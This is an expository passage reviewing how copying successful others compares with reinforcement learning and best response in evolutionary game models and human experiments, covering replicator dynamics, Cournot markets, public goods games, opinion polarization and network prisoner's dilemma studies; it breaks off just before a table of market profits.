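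Researchers can use records of individuals to tell copying from reinforcement. People who copy should switch to hawk after seeing a successful hawk, and should stop switching when other people's results are hidden. Those who reinforce should switch in response to their own payoffs, whether or not they can see anyone else's. The distinction also matters for policy, because publishing farmers' yields could speed up the spread of a better crop among copiers but would not affect farmers who follow Cross's rule.

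### When the steps are large

The match between these mechanisms holds only when each step is small. *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics* (Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, 2024) compares biological selection, proportional imitation and exponential weights when a whole population updates at regular intervals.

They used a game in which it pays to differ from others. Two people meet at random and choose A or B. If they choose the same, both get nothing. If they choose differently, the A user gets γ_A and the B user gets γ_B, both positive. The only equilibrium in which both choices are in use has a share

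p = γ_A / (γ_A + γ_B)

of A users. Under the replicator equation, the population reaches p from any starting mix of the two choices.

Scale the payoffs so that γ_A + γ_B = 1. Let x be the current share of A users and δ the step size. For selection, δ is the time between generations. For copying, it measures how much switching takes place between updates, and for exponential weights how strongly people react to one period's payoffs. The next share of A users is:

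- selection: x × [1 + δp(1 − x)] / [1 + δx(1 − x)]
- proportional imitation: x + δx(1 − x)(p − x)
- exponential weights: x / [x + (1 − x)e^(δ(x − p))]

When δ is small, selection, proportional imitation and exponential weights are almost the same. With p = 0.45, δ = 10 and a starting share of x = 0.5, selection moves the share to 0.464 and then 0.454. Proportional imitation moves it to 0.375 and then 0.551, and exponential weights move it to 0.378 and then 0.556. The last two rules overshoot the equilibrium on both steps, and by more on the second.

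Selection avoids this because a type's growth is divided by the whole population's growth, which limits how far the shares can move. As δ goes to infinity, the formula takes the population to p in one generation.

Falniowski and Mertikopoulos proved the following:

| Mechanism | Position of p | Long-run behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selection | anywhere | converges to p for every δ |
| Proportional imitation | below 1/3 or above 2/3 | converges to p for every permitted δ |
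| Proportional imitation | between 1/3 and 2/3 | converges if δ is at most 2/[p(1 − p)]; above that, almost no starting point leads to p |
| Proportional imitation | between about 0.444 and 0.556 | also becomes chaotic once δ is large enough |
| Exponential weights | exactly 1/2 | converges if δ is at most 8; above that, alternates between two shares |
| Exponential weights | anywhere else | converges if δ is at most 2/[p(1 − p)]; becomes chaotic once δ is large enough |

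For proportional imitation, δ can't exceed the smaller of 4/p² and 4/(1 − p)², because a larger δ would give shares below 0 or above 1. Chaos here means that there are uncountably many starting shares for which any two paths repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and then separate. Long-run prediction becomes impossible even though nothing in the model is random. Vilone, Robledo and Sánchez (2011), in *Chaos and unpredictability in evolutionary dynamics in discrete time*, had already found chaos in a discrete replicator equation with only two strategies.

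Copying and exponential weights lose stability at the same step size but become chaotic at different ones. With p = 0.45, both stop converging at about δ = 8.1. Cycles of period three, which imply chaos, appear at about δ = 12.5 under copying and δ = 55.5 under exponential weights.

Only payoff differences matter for these two mechanisms, so the hawk-dove game can be treated as the case γ_A = 1 and γ_B = 2, with hawk as A. Its equilibrium of 1/3 hawks lies exactly on the border, and copying converges for every permitted step. Exponential weights become unstable when the step exceeds 3 in the game's original payoff units. With a step of 4, they move a population from 30% hawks to 39%, then 24%, then 48%.

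These are large steps. With a step of 3, a payoff advantage of one point in a single round multiplies a person's odds of playing hawk by 20. Copying becomes unstable only if δ is above 8, which is even less plausible. If each person observes one other person per round and copies with a probability proportional to the gap in mean payoffs, δ can't be higher than 2 in the scaled game, because a higher value would push the copying probability above 1 in some population states. For δ to exceed 8, people would have to get several chances to switch before anyone noticed that the payoffs had changed, as might happen if a town published its traffic figures only once a month.

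## Where copying and learning lead to different outcomes

Copying and learning both lead to the replicator equation when steps are small and the population is large and well-mixed. They can produce quite different outcomes in small groups, where one person's choice changes everyone else's payoff, and on networks, where people meet only their neighbours.

### Three firms in one market

Suppose three firms in a Cournot market sell the same product, and each chooses how much to produce. The profit on each unit is 12 minus total output. At the Nash equilibrium, each firm produces 3 units at a profit of 3 per unit, so it earns 9.

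If one firm raises its output to 4, the margin falls to 2. That firm now earns 8 and the other two earn 6 each. It is worse off than before, but its rivals have lost more. Under imitate-the-best, firms consider only who earned most, so the rivals also raise their output to 4. The margin then falls to zero and nobody earns anything.

In general, if two firms produce q and the third produces q′, the third firm's lead over each rival is

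(q′ − q)(12 − 2q − q′).

If one firm moves to 4 while the others stay at q, it earns 2(4 − q)² more than each of them, which is positive unless q is 4. If the others already produce 4, a firm that switches to q′ earns (q′ − 4)² less than they do, so nobody copies it. Imitators leave 4 only if two firms make different mistakes in the same round. For example, if one firm switches to 2 and another to 5, the margin is 1 and the firm producing 5 earns the most.

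The economist Fernando Vega-Redondo proved the general result in 1997. If imitators make mistakes, but rarely enough, they spend nearly all their time at the competitive output, where firms behave as if they couldn't affect the price. The mistakes are essential because without them, imitators who all produce 3 would keep producing 3.

A firm that best-responds instead produces half the difference between 12 and its rivals' combined output. When all three firms produce 4, a firm's best reply is to cut its output to 2 and earn 4 instead of nothing. Its rivals then earn 8 each, so an imitator would go back to 4. If the firms revise in turn, their new outputs are 2, 3, 3.5, 2.75 and so on, and each settles at 3. If they all revise at once, they alternate between 4 and 2 forever. Ding, Weidenholzer and Zhang (2025), in *Evolving Rules*, prove that best responders converge to the Nash equilibrium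 if they sometimes keep their old output by chance. They assume that the price falls at least as steeply at high output as at low output, and that the cost of making an extra unit never falls as output rises.

Imitators end up at different outcomes from learners because they respond to relative payoffs. Ania (2005), in *Evolutionary stability and Nash equilibrium in finite populations*, looks for games in which this makes no difference. One is a constant-sum game, where whatever one player gains the others lose, so players who raise their own payoff also raise it relative to the others' average. Another is price competition between firms that sell an identical product, when each extra unit costs more to make than the last. Copying the most profitable firm's price then never lowers the copier's own profit, and the stable prices are all Nash equilibria. In the Cournot example, by contrast,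 copying the output of 4 cuts a firm's profit from 6 to 4 if the third firm doesn't change its output.

The outcome also depends on which market the copied firm is in. Ueda (2025), in *Unbeatable imitation of a friend*, notes that Cournot firms reach the competitive outcome if they copy rivals, but the Nash outcome if they copy firms in the same position in other markets. Suppose every firm in two separate markets produces 3 units. A firm that raises its output to 4 earns 8, while its counterpart in the other market still earns 9, so the counterpart has no reason to follow. Comparing firms across markets leaves out the damage that the extra unit does to rivals in the first firm's own market.

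### Firms that can change how they decide

Ding and colleagues let firms choose between imitate-the-best and best response. Occasionally, a firm compares the average profit each firm has made since adopting its current rule, and it may switch to the rule of the firm with the highest average. Except by mistake, it can't adopt a rule that no firm is using. Both rules, including best response, therefore spread by copying.

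With two imitators and one best responder, the imitators can each keep producing 4 and earn 8, while the best responder produces 2 and earns 4. The economist Burkhard Schipper showed in 2009 that imitators earn more than best responders in the long run if no firm can change its rule, and he conjectured that imitators would take over if firms could switch.

Ding and colleagues find that best responders can take over too. Suppose three imitators have each produced 4 and earned nothing for ten rounds. One switches to best response by mistake, cuts its output to 2 and earns 4. Its rivals earn 8 in that round, but their average over all eleven rounds is 0.73, compared with 4 for best response, so best response looks like the better rule and they may adopt it. This advantage is temporary, because after ten such rounds the imitators' average would also reach 4.

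Returning from the Nash equilibrium to zero profit takes just as few steps. If a best responder at the equilibrium switches to imitation by mistake, it keeps producing 3 and earns the same as everyone else. Because neither rule earns more, the others may also switch to imitation, and a single experiment with 4 then starts the decline to zero profit.

If mistakes about rules are rarer than mistakes about output, two situations remain likely in the long run: every firm best-responds and produces 3, or every firm imitates and produces 4. If both kinds of mistake are equally common, imitators can also settle on many other shared outputs. With three firms and fine enough steps, the shared output can be anything from 0 to 12 per firm in this example, including 2, which maximises their joint profit. The theorem covers which states remain likely as mistakes become extremely rare, but not how long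 a market stays in any of them. For an industry that lasts a few decades, the starting point may matter more than the long-run result.

### Can a clever opponent exploit an imitator?

An imitator who follows a fixed rule is predictable, so an opponent might be able to exploit it. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2010), in *Unbeatable Imitation*, tested this with the toughest opponent they could define. Two players repeat a symmetric game forever, and the imitator copies the opponent's last action only if the opponent earned more. The opponent knows this rule and the imitator's first move, never makes a mistake, and wants the largest possible total lead.

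Suppose an imitator starts as a dove in a hawk-dove game with a prize of 2 and an injury cost of 6. The opponent can play hawk and get ahead by 2. From then on the imitator plays hawk, and the opponent can only match it or fall behind, so the opponent's total lead never exceeds 2, however many rounds they play. Duersch and colleagues call imitation "essentially unbeatable" when the opponent's total lead can't exceed the largest lead possible in one round. Imitation meets this condition in every symmetric game with two players and two actions.

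It also holds for a Cournot market with two firms. If the margin is again 12 minus total output, an opponent that produces q′ against the imitator's q gets ahead by

(q′ − q)(12 − q − q′) = F(q′) − F(q), where F(q) = 12q − q².

The imitator then moves to q′, so F(q′) is subtracted in the next round's lead. When the leads are added up, the terms in between cancel, leaving the last value of F minus the first. F is 32 at the Nash output of 4 and never exceeds 36, so an opponent who starts at the Nash output can gain at most 4 points on the imitator in total, however many steps it takes.

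An imitator can be hard to beat and still do badly, because the result concerns relative payoffs, the same measure that misleads imitators. An opponent who collects those 4 points leads the imitator to raise its output to 6, where both firms' profits have fallen from 16 to zero.

Rock-paper-scissors is the exception because an opponent can beat an imitator in every round. An imitator who starts with rock loses to paper, copies paper, loses to scissors, copies scissors and loses to rock, so the opponent's lead grows without limit. Duersch and colleagues prove that, in finite symmetric two-player games, an unlimited lead is possible only if the game contains a cycle of this kind, meaning a set of actions in which each earns less than another in the set when the two meet. Public goods games, price competition and many bargaining games have no such cycle.

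The protection almost disappears when the imitator copies somebody in another group. In Ueda's example, Alice and Bob work for the same firm, where Alice runs the apple juice business and Bob runs the orange juice business. Alice copies Bob and wants to avoid doing worse than him. But if they both play dove while Alice's competitor plays hawk and Bob's plays dove, Alice earns 0 and Bob earns 1 in every round, and copying Bob doesn't help her because she already plays dove.

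Ueda proves that imitation is safe in this setting only if a player's payoff doesn't depend on what anyone else in the group does. Exploration can make imitation safe in some other games too. Suppose one action always yields 1, another always yields −1, and the rest yield 1 or −1 depending on the competitor. A pure imitator can get stuck at −1 with the same action that earns the friend 1, but an imitator who sometimes tries actions at random will find the one that always yields 1.

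### Cooperation among copiers and Q-learners

In the public goods game, each member of a group can put one unit into a pool. The pool is multiplied by a factor r and divided equally among all members, whether or not they contributed. In a group of five, a contributor gets back r/5 of their own unit, so keeping it always earns more when r is below 5. *The Role of Noise in the Spatial Public Goods Game* (2016) reports the same threshold for copiers in an infinite well-mixed population, where nobody ends up contributing if r is below 5 and everyone does if it is above 5.

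On a square grid, where people play with their four neighbours, copiers can sustain some cooperation at a lower r. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning*, compared copying under the Fermi rule with Q-learning in simulations of 10,000 players. Each Q-learner noticed only whether cooperators or defectors were in the majority among the four neighbours, or whether there was a tie. They gave new experience a weight of 0.1, discounted next round's value by a factor of 0.9, and acted at random 1% of the time. Cooperation appeared above these values of r:

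| Players | Threshold for r |
| --- | --- |
| Fermi copiers, s = 10 | 4.59 |
| Fermi copiers who all revise at once | 4.80 |
| Q-learners | 3.29 |
| Q-learners who may stay out of the game | 2.02 |

Copiers and learners also cooperate in different patterns. Among copiers, cooperators survive in clusters, where they benefit from each other's contributions, while among Q-learners they are scattered across the grid.

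When r = 3.32, a player with one cooperating neighbour earns 0.33 by contributing and 0.66 by defecting, so defecting is better for now. But defecting also helps bring about a neighbourhood in which everybody defects and earns nothing. A player who values the future has a reason to avoid that, and in the simulations such players switch back and forth between contributing and defecting.

The last threshold in the table follows from the payoffs. Players who stay out receive 1, while each player in a group of only cooperators earns r − 1, which is more than 1 only if r is above 2. When r is between 2.13 and 2.50, however, increasing it reduces cooperation. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to players wavering between defecting and staying out, which makes their neighbours' future payoffs harder to predict.

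Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2009), in *Topology independent impact of noise on cooperation in spatial public goods games*, found that the copying threshold changes with group size and the amount of noise in copying, and that cooperation in groups of five on a square grid does best when copying is almost free of noise. *Heterogeneous contributions can jeopardize cooperation in the Public Goods Game* (2023) instead finds the lowest threshold, about 4.3, at a moderate noise level. The payoffs may also not be comparable, because Szolnoki and colleagues add up a player's earnings from all five of the player's groups, while the Q-learners count only the group centred on themselves. Still, the Q-learners' threshold of 3.29 is well below even the lowest figure for copying.

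The gap is partly due to patience, not just to learning from one's own experience, because the Q-learners also look ahead and the copiers don't. When Zheng and colleagues made the learners short-sighted, or made them forget quickly, cooperation failed. Their later review reports a milder effect for two Q-learners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation is high if both learn slowly and care about the future, and some of it survives if they learn slowly but are short-sighted.

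More information doesn't necessarily help learners. In *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*, Ku, Ou and colleagues (2026) varied the number of neighbours from 1 to 12 in a prisoner's dilemma on a grid. Cooperation was highest with three. Players with one neighbour cooperated only when they happened to explore, and those with twelve rarely cooperated for more than one round in a row. Each player keeps a separate pair of values for each possible number of cooperating neighbours, so a player with twelve neighbours has 13 situations to learn about, some of which hardly ever occur.

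Earlier work on copying had also found that a moderate number of neighbours is best, though there the reason was that large neighbourhoods break up the clusters that protect cooperators. Either mechanism can therefore produce the same hump-shaped curve.

The difference is clearer among hubs, the few people in some networks who have many contacts. When people copy each other, hubs usually cooperate and sustain cooperation in the network. Under Q-learning, hubs almost always defect, and cooperation is highest among people with about four contacts. Ku and colleagues take this as evidence of a basic difference between copying and Q-learning, but some of the contrast may come from how they calculate payoffs. Their players receive an average per neighbour, so hubs don't get the high totals that can attract copiers in Yang's opinion model.

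### Learning which opinion meets with approval

Opinions can also respond to experience, if one counts other people's reactions as the payoff. Banisch and Olbrich (2017), in *Opinion Polarization by Learning from Social Feedback*, give each person a value for each of two opinions. The person expresses the opinion with the higher value, apart from a 10% chance of exploring, and a random contact agrees or disagrees. Agreement counts as a reward r of 1 and disagreement as −1. The value of the expressed opinion then becomes

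0.95 × old value + 0.05 × r.

Suppose someone values opinion A at 0.2 and opinion B at 0.1. One disagreement lowers the value of A to 0.14, and a second lowers it to 0.083, which is below the value of B, so the person starts to express B. Someone who began with a value of 0.8 for A would need many more disagreements to change sides.

If the contacts' opinions stay fixed, the value of each opinion approaches the average response to it. Someone with six contacts who hold A and four who hold B ends up with 0.2 for A and −0.2 for B. Someone whose contacts all hold A ends up with 1 for A and −1 for B, even if those contacts are barely convinced, because they still express A. Groups of like-minded people therefore become more certain over time without hearing new arguments.

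Two such groups can hold opposite opinions indefinitely while staying in contact. Consider a person with ten contacts in their own group, who all hold A, and one contact in another group, who holds B. Expressing A brings an average reward of 9/11 and expressing B brings −9/11, so the person sticks with A. In the voter model, where people copy a random contact, the same person would adopt B one time in eleven. Others could then copy B from this person, so the disagreement would eventually end.

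According to Banisch and Olbrich, disagreement can last only if the network can be divided into two groups so that every member has at least as many contacts inside their own group as outside it. Nobody can then gain approval by switching sides on their own. In simulations on networks that linked people to those nearby, polarization was common even though a chain of contacts connected everyone. On random networks without communities, a connected population always reached consensus.

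The condition assumes that people know the average reaction they would get. Real learners get one reaction at a time, and a run of disagreements can make somebody switch opinions and set off a cascade. In simulations with two communities of 500 people, polarization therefore broke down with fewer links between the communities than the condition allows. Smaller learning steps brought the results closer to the condition's prediction.

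With two opinions, a disagreement reveals exactly what the other person thinks, so a learner receives the same information as a copier in the voter model. The difference is how much a single encounter counts. The stable division comes from weighing many reactions before changing sides, which a copying rule can also do. Someone who copied the majority of all their contacts would also keep the group's opinion under Banisch and Olbrich's condition. Simple copying does, however, leave out the learner's growing conviction.

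Banisch and Olbrich also separate the opinion people express from how strongly they hold it, and later models add the choice of whether to speak at all. *Modeling Public Opinion Dynamics* (2025) studies the "spiral of silence", in which people who think they are in the minority keep quiet and so make their side look even smaller. The paper applies an earlier model of this process, by Gaisbauer, Olbrich and Banisch, to networks with realistic clusters of friends.

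### Copiers who live off learners

Real populations probably contain both copiers and learners. Copying takes little effort, but somebody has to discover what works. In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers argued that copying can therefore spread without making people any better off on average.

Suppose the right behaviour is worth 10. A learner always finds it, at a cost of 4, and so earns 6. A copier pays nothing and imitates a random member of the previous generation. In each generation there is a 20% chance that conditions change and all earlier behaviour becomes useless. If p is the share of copiers and q is the average chance that a copier has the right behaviour, then

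q = 0.8 × [(1 − p) + pq].

When copiers are rare, nearly everyone they could imitate is a learner, so q is close to 0.8 and copiers earn about 8. This is more than learners earn, so copying spreads. As it spreads, copiers increasingly copy other copiers, whose behaviour may be out of date. Their advantage disappears when copiers reach 62.5% of the population and q falls to 0.6. Everyone then earns 6 on average, the same as before anyone copied.

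The population's average payoff peaks at 6.4, when about 37% of its members are copiers. Copiers earn about 7.2 at that point, so more individuals start copying and the average falls. Biologists describe similar situations in terms of producers, which find food, and scroungers, which take a share of it.

Copying selectively, for instance by choosing someone who is visibly doing well, doesn't raise the long-run average payoff in this model. It lets a given number of learners support more copiers, but learners still earn 6, and copying spreads until copiers earn 6 too. If the learners disappeared altogether, the next change in conditions would leave everyone with useless behaviour.

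Copying selectively works better. Suppose people copy first, notice whether the behaviour works, and learn for themselves only if it doesn't. If everyone does this, the whole population has the right behaviour in every generation. People have to learn only after a change, so their average payoff is 10 − 0.2 × 4 = 9.2. Even if checking had a cost, they would do better than pure learners as long as it was below 3.2. Rogers's conclusion doesn't apply here because people learn only when copying has failed, which lowers the average cost of learning. The strategy requires people to be able to tell when a behaviour has stopped working, which is easier for a fishing spot than for a retirement plan.

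In *Group level effects of social versus individual learning*, Jost and Li (2013) tested mixed populations in a bargaining game. Buyers and sellers meet in random pairs and trade if the buyer's offer, between 0 and 50, is at least what the seller asks. When both sides had only learners of the same kind, neither side had an advantage and the natural price was 25. When half the sellers started as imitators who copied their best-paid neighbour, the price settled at about 27. Putting the imitators among the buyers instead helped the buyers.

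The share of imitators among the sellers rose from 50% to 88%, fell to 22%, and finally reached 100%. The price had settled long before they took over, so there was nothing left to learn. This is a weaker answer to Rogers than it first appears, because the sellers gained 2 points per trade at the buyers' expense without anyone discovering a better way to trade, and no later change in conditions tested the all-imitator population.

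Jost and Li also ran a tournament between ten copying rules. Copying the neighbour with the highest payoff came first, followed by copying whoever had the highest payoff among several random people. But copying someone with an above-average payoff did worse than copying a random person.

In social dilemmas, mixing copying and learning can also increase cooperation. The review by Zheng and colleagues describes several models that combine rules, such as Q-learning with the Fermi rule, and in which some ratio of the rules often produces more cooperation than either rule alone. But a population might not reach that ratio if people could choose their rule. In Rogers's model, individuals have an incentive to copy even at the ratio that is best for the group, which moves the population away from it.

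## Experiments on whether people copy success

Copying and learning can produce the same changes in a population over time, so experimenters who want to tell them apart have to record what each individual sees and does. Most have used a prisoner's dilemma played on a network. In each round, a player chooses whether to cooperate or defect with all neighbours at once, then sees what the neighbours did and, usually, what they earned.

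### A prisoner's dilemma on a grid

Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, put 400 biology students into 25 groups of 16. Each group played on a four-by-four grid with opposite edges joined, so everyone had four neighbours. In 15 groups the neighbours stayed the same for all 25 rounds, and in the other 10 the computer moved everyone to a new position each round. After every round, players saw the actions and payoffs of the neighbours they had just played.

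Two cooperators earned 30 cents each, and two defectors earned 10 cents each. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector earned 40 cents and the cooperator nothing. Defecting therefore earned 10 cents more per neighbour, or 40 cents more per round, whatever the neighbours did. A cooperator could still earn more than a defector elsewhere on the grid. A cooperator with four cooperating neighbours earned €1.20, while a defector with only one cooperating neighbour earned €0.70.

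In an experiment by Traulsen and colleagues, about 70% of players cooperated in the first round, and cooperation then declined. Many grid models predict more cooperation when players keep the same neighbours, because cooperators can form clusters. But the researchers found no stable clusters, and no significant difference in cooperation between players with fixed neighbours and players whose neighbours changed.

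They argue that clusters didn't survive because players explored too much. Even when a player and all four neighbours had done the same thing, the player often did the opposite in the next round. Defectors surrounded by defectors switched in 25% of 1,400 cases, and cooperators surrounded by cooperators switched in 28% of cases, though there were only 45. These players can't have been copying a neighbour, because no neighbour was using the other action. They may still have had good reasons to switch. For example, a cooperator among cooperators might defect to get the highest possible payoff before somebody else does.

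When neighbours did use the other action, players were more likely to switch to it the more its best-paid user had earned. A Fermi rule with a sensitivity of s = 1.20 roughly described this. But Traulsen and colleagues also fitted separate curves to cooperators and defectors. In these curves, the chance of switching at equal payoffs was 53% for a cooperator and 31% for a defector, whereas the Fermi rule gives 50% for both, so something other than the payoff gap was making defectors less likely to switch.

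### Where the 62% figure comes from

Zheng and colleagues write in their review that imitation accounts for about 62% of strategic choices, citing this experiment. In the original paper, 62% is the share of choices at the start of the game that matched imitate-the-best, meaning that the player used the action that had just earned the most among the player and their neighbours.

The share of choices that disagreed with the rule started at 38% and shrank by about 4% of its value each round, so the 38% figure describes the first few rounds. Averaged over the 24 occasions on which players could revise, the share was about 25%, which means about 75% of choices agreed with the rule.

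Neither percentage measures copying, because many of the choices that agreed involved no change of action. If everyone in a neighbourhood had defected and the player defected again, that counted as agreement. In 1,445 situations, a player and all four neighbours had done the same thing, and the player repeated that action in roughly three quarters of them. These repeats alone make up about 19% of the 5,760 decisions in the groups with fixed neighbours.

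With two actions to choose from, a player who chooses at random will agree with the rule half the time. Traulsen and colleagues allowed for this in their own model. If the 38% of choices that disagreed with the rule at the start of the game were random, then another 38% must have agreed with it by chance, which leaves 24% for imitation. Over the whole game, the same calculation gives about 50%.

Even those figures are probably too high. The model treats every choice as either a coin toss or imitation, so it counts a player who prefers to defect as an imitator whenever defection happens to be the best-paid action nearby.

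### Comparing the match with chance

In *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) reanalysed data from the same 400 students and showed that defection was almost always the best-paid action. They too found that about 75% of choices matched the action of the best-paid neighbour, and this share was nearly identical to the share of players who defected.

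Suppose people defect 75% of the time regardless of what their neighbours do or earn, and defection is the best-paid action in 95% of neighbourhoods. They will match the best-paid action in 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 72.5% of cases without copying anyone. An observed match rate of 75% would be only 2.5 percentage points higher.

Grujić and colleagues estimated the real benchmark with a randomization test. They kept every player's sequence of choices but assigned the players to random neighbourhoods, then counted the matches again. Any match in the shuffled data must be a coincidence, because the players had never seen these neighbours. The real data had slightly more matches than the average of 10,000 shuffles, and the difference was statistically significant with both fixed and changing neighbours.

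Players responded to something in their neighbourhood, but the test can't identify what. Someone who stops cooperating because three neighbours have just defected will usually also make the same choice as the best-paid neighbour. That person may be retaliating or expecting more defection, without caring what anybody earned.

An independent experiment by Grujić, Fosco and colleagues, *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* (2010), found even less evidence of copying. It placed 169 volunteers on a 13-by-13 grid, with eight neighbours each. Two cooperators earned 7 cents each, a defector earned 10 cents from a cooperator, and anyone who met a defector got nothing. The volunteers played 47 rounds with fixed neighbours, 60 rounds with neighbours who changed every round, and 58 rounds with a new set of fixed neighbours.

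More than 70% of choices in the two fixed parts matched the best-paid neighbour's action, but the match was just as high by chance in 1,000 shuffles. In the questionnaire afterwards, no player said they had imitated their best neighbour. Grujić and colleagues also simulated imitate-the-best on the same grid with the same payoffs. Cooperation in the simulations ended at zero or close to 100%, depending on how the players started, while among the real players it levelled off at around 20%.

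The shuffling tests therefore give conflicting results on whether there is any excess over chance, but any excess is small. The two experiments differ in payoffs, number of neighbours and size, and any of these differences could explain the conflict.

### Moody conditional cooperation

The 169 players did react to their neighbours' actions. Players who had cooperated in the last round were more likely to cooperate again when more of their neighbours had cooperated. For players who had defected, having more cooperating neighbours made little difference or even made them slightly less likely to cooperate. Grujić and colleagues called this moody conditional cooperation, where the "mood" is the player's own last action.

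Cimini and Sánchez (2014), in *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks*, write the pattern as two probabilities. With x for the share of neighbours who cooperated in the last round, a player cooperates with probability

- r + px after cooperating,
- q after defecting.

Suppose r is 0.3, p is 0.4 and q is 0.2. A player who cooperated and saw half the neighbours do the same cooperates again with probability 0.5, and one who defected cooperates with probability 0.2 in any case. In a large well-mixed population, the share of cooperators c then settles where

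c = c(0.3 + 0.4c) + 0.2(1 − c),

which gives c = 0.25. That is close to what experimenters usually see, although payoffs appear nowhere in the rule.

The pattern isn't ordinary conformity either. A conformist would move towards the majority whether they had last cooperated or defected, while players who have just defected mostly ignore a cooperative majority. Moods might be an illusion created by pooling different people's choices. If some people nearly always cooperate and others nearly always defect, the last action will predict the next one even if nobody has moods. Grujić and colleagues partly addressed this objection by excluding everyone who always or mostly did the same thing. The pattern remained among the other players, who numbered 125 of 169 in the first part and 91 in the last.

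Cimini and Sánchez count at least five experiments that show the pattern, including one with visitors aged 17 to 87 at a Barcelona fair. It also appears in the data from the 400 students, where defectors became less likely to cooperate as more neighbours cooperated.

The meaning of this is less clear. The 169 volunteers behaved very differently when their neighbours changed every round. Grujić and colleagues took this to suggest that players were reciprocating, because you can reward a neighbour for cooperating only if you will meet again. But the students behaved in much the same way with fixed and with changing neighbours, even though those with changing neighbours knew nothing about the past actions of the people they were about to play. Experience may partly explain the difference, because the volunteers had played 47 rounds with fixed neighbours before theirs began to change, while the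 students with changing neighbours were new to the game.

Cimini and Sánchez asked which kind of adjustment could produce moody players. They simulated players who each had their own values of p, q and r and revised them after every round. Under the copying rules, including proportional imitation, the Fermi rule and imitate-the-best, usually only one set of values survived, a different one in each run. Cooperation also depended on the shape of the network, which it doesn't in the experiments. Best response led everyone to defect.

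Only reinforcement learning reproduced the experimental pattern. In this version, players repeated actions that met their aspiration and avoided the others. Cooperation settled at about 30% on every network, and the values of p, q and r clustered near those from the experiments.

This required aspirations between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation. With higher aspirations, cooperation rose to about 50%, and with lower ones a well-mixed population stopped cooperating. Cimini and Sánchez defend the middle range by showing that aspirations stay there when players adjust them to their own earnings. Still, a simulation can show only that reinforcement learning is sufficient to produce the behaviour. Zheng and colleagues, who favour reinforcement learning, concede that other models of limited rationality might fit as well and that the basic principles of reinforcement learning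 lack direct experimental tests.

### Hiding other people's payoffs

A more direct test is to hide neighbours' earnings, which people would need to see to copy success. Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, did this with 144 people in Brussels, mostly students, who played 50 rounds of a game on four-by-four grids. Two cooperators earned 5 points each, and two defectors earned 1 each. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector earned 6 and the cooperator earned nothing. All players saw their neighbours' actions, while 80 also saw their neighbours' earnings and 64 did not.

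In both groups, cooperation began at about 50% and fell to around 30% within ten rounds. The distribution of cooperation across players didn't differ significantly between the groups, but in a regression on individual decisions, those who saw payoffs cooperated somewhat less.

The clearer difference was in how people switched. The chance of changing action rose with the payoff gap in both groups, but more steeply when players could see it. The fitted regression implies these probabilities of switching:

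| Neighbours' lead in points | Payoffs hidden | Payoffs shown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 29% | 29% |
| 10 | 35% | 44% |
| 20 | 41% | 60% |

People couldn't see the gap in earnings they responded to, but they could infer something about it from the rules of the game, their own payoff and their neighbours' actions. A cooperator with four defecting neighbours, for example, earns nothing and can work out that each neighbour has earned at least 9 points. Such a player also has a good reason to change action without considering the neighbours' earnings.

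The players with hidden payoffs therefore provide a baseline. They responded to the gap about 40% as strongly as the players who saw payoffs (0.026 against 0.064 per point in the regression), so seeing the payoffs can explain only the remaining 60% or so of the latter group's response. The experiment with 400 students had no baseline because everyone saw payoffs. Some of the rise in switching that looked like imitation there may have had the same causes as in the hidden group.

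Grujić and Lenaerts take the remainder as evidence that people imitate more successful neighbours. They also mention that a visible gap might instead provoke a stronger emotional reaction. A cooperator who sees a defector earn 19 points might defect out of anger, which would produce the same data.

The evidence is also weaker than it looks from the number of decisions. The regressions treat each of the roughly 7,000 decisions as an independent observation, but players in the same session react to each other, and there were only five sessions with visible payoffs and four without. A bad start in one session would affect all 16 people in it.

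Players' own past actions mattered most. In a further regression, having cooperated in the last round raised a player's chance of cooperating by 35 percentage points, while each cooperating neighbour added less than 3 points.

An earlier study, Kirchkamp and Nagel's *Naive learning and cooperation in network experiments*, varied payoff information, found no effect, and concluded that naive imitation may be negligible. According to Grujić and Lenaerts, one group in that study saw what each neighbour had earned, while the other saw only the average payoffs of nearby cooperators and defectors. Both groups could therefore compare the success of the two actions, so the lack of a difference shows only that the form of the information didn't matter much and doesn't contradict the Brussels result.

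### Paying to see what others earned

People may also differ in whether they want to know what others earned. Kovářík, Mengel and Romero (2012), in *Learning in Network Games*, tested this by charging for information. Students in Maastricht, arranged in networks of eight, played 20 rounds of a four-action game in which neighbours did best by choosing different actions. In the main treatments, 136 players had to pay to see anything, even their own payoff. Each item about actions or payoffs cost about 1.3 cents, and information about who was linked to whom cost ten times as much.

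About half of the players paid to see their neighbours' past actions, and slightly fewer paid to see their own payoffs. Only 11% or 12% asked what their neighbours had earned, and players who never asked can't have been copying the neighbour who earned the most.

Kovářík and colleagues combined these requests with the players' choices to estimate how many people followed each of four rules. On a circular network, they first classified 62% of players as imitators. But these players almost never looked up the information that imitation requires, so the researchers dropped imitation from the set of rules. They then classified 57% of players as reinforcement learners and 43% as best-responding to their neighbours' last actions. They warn that estimates from choices alone are badly biased, and that the bias is likely to be worse in games with only two actions, such as the prisoner's dilemma.

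Charging for information could have discouraged imitation, which needs more pieces of information than reinforcement does. When information was free, players asked for nearly all of it, so they had some interest in their neighbours' earnings. But Kovářík and colleagues also ran treatments in which everyone saw everything, and players didn't behave significantly differently. If the price had stopped many people from imitating, one would expect some difference.

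### Whom people copy in a market

The strongest evidence for copying comes from a different kind of game. In *Imitation* (a 2005 working paper, published in a journal in 2007), Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler had 162 people in Bonn play firms in Cournot markets. Each market had three firms, which chose among five outputs labelled only with letters. The players knew only that their profit depended on their own choice and those of two other players.

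Each player had one of three roles, and the computer formed new markets in each of the 60 rounds. Some players saw the actions and profits of their two competitors, others saw those of players with the same role in other markets, and a third group saw both. Vega-Redondo predicts zero profit for firms that copy their competitors, while firms that copy their counterparts in other markets should reach the Nash equilibrium, with a profit of 900.

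For comparison, Apesteguia and colleagues simulated firms that imitated the best firm they could see 80% of the time and chose at random otherwise. Average profits over the last 30 rounds were:

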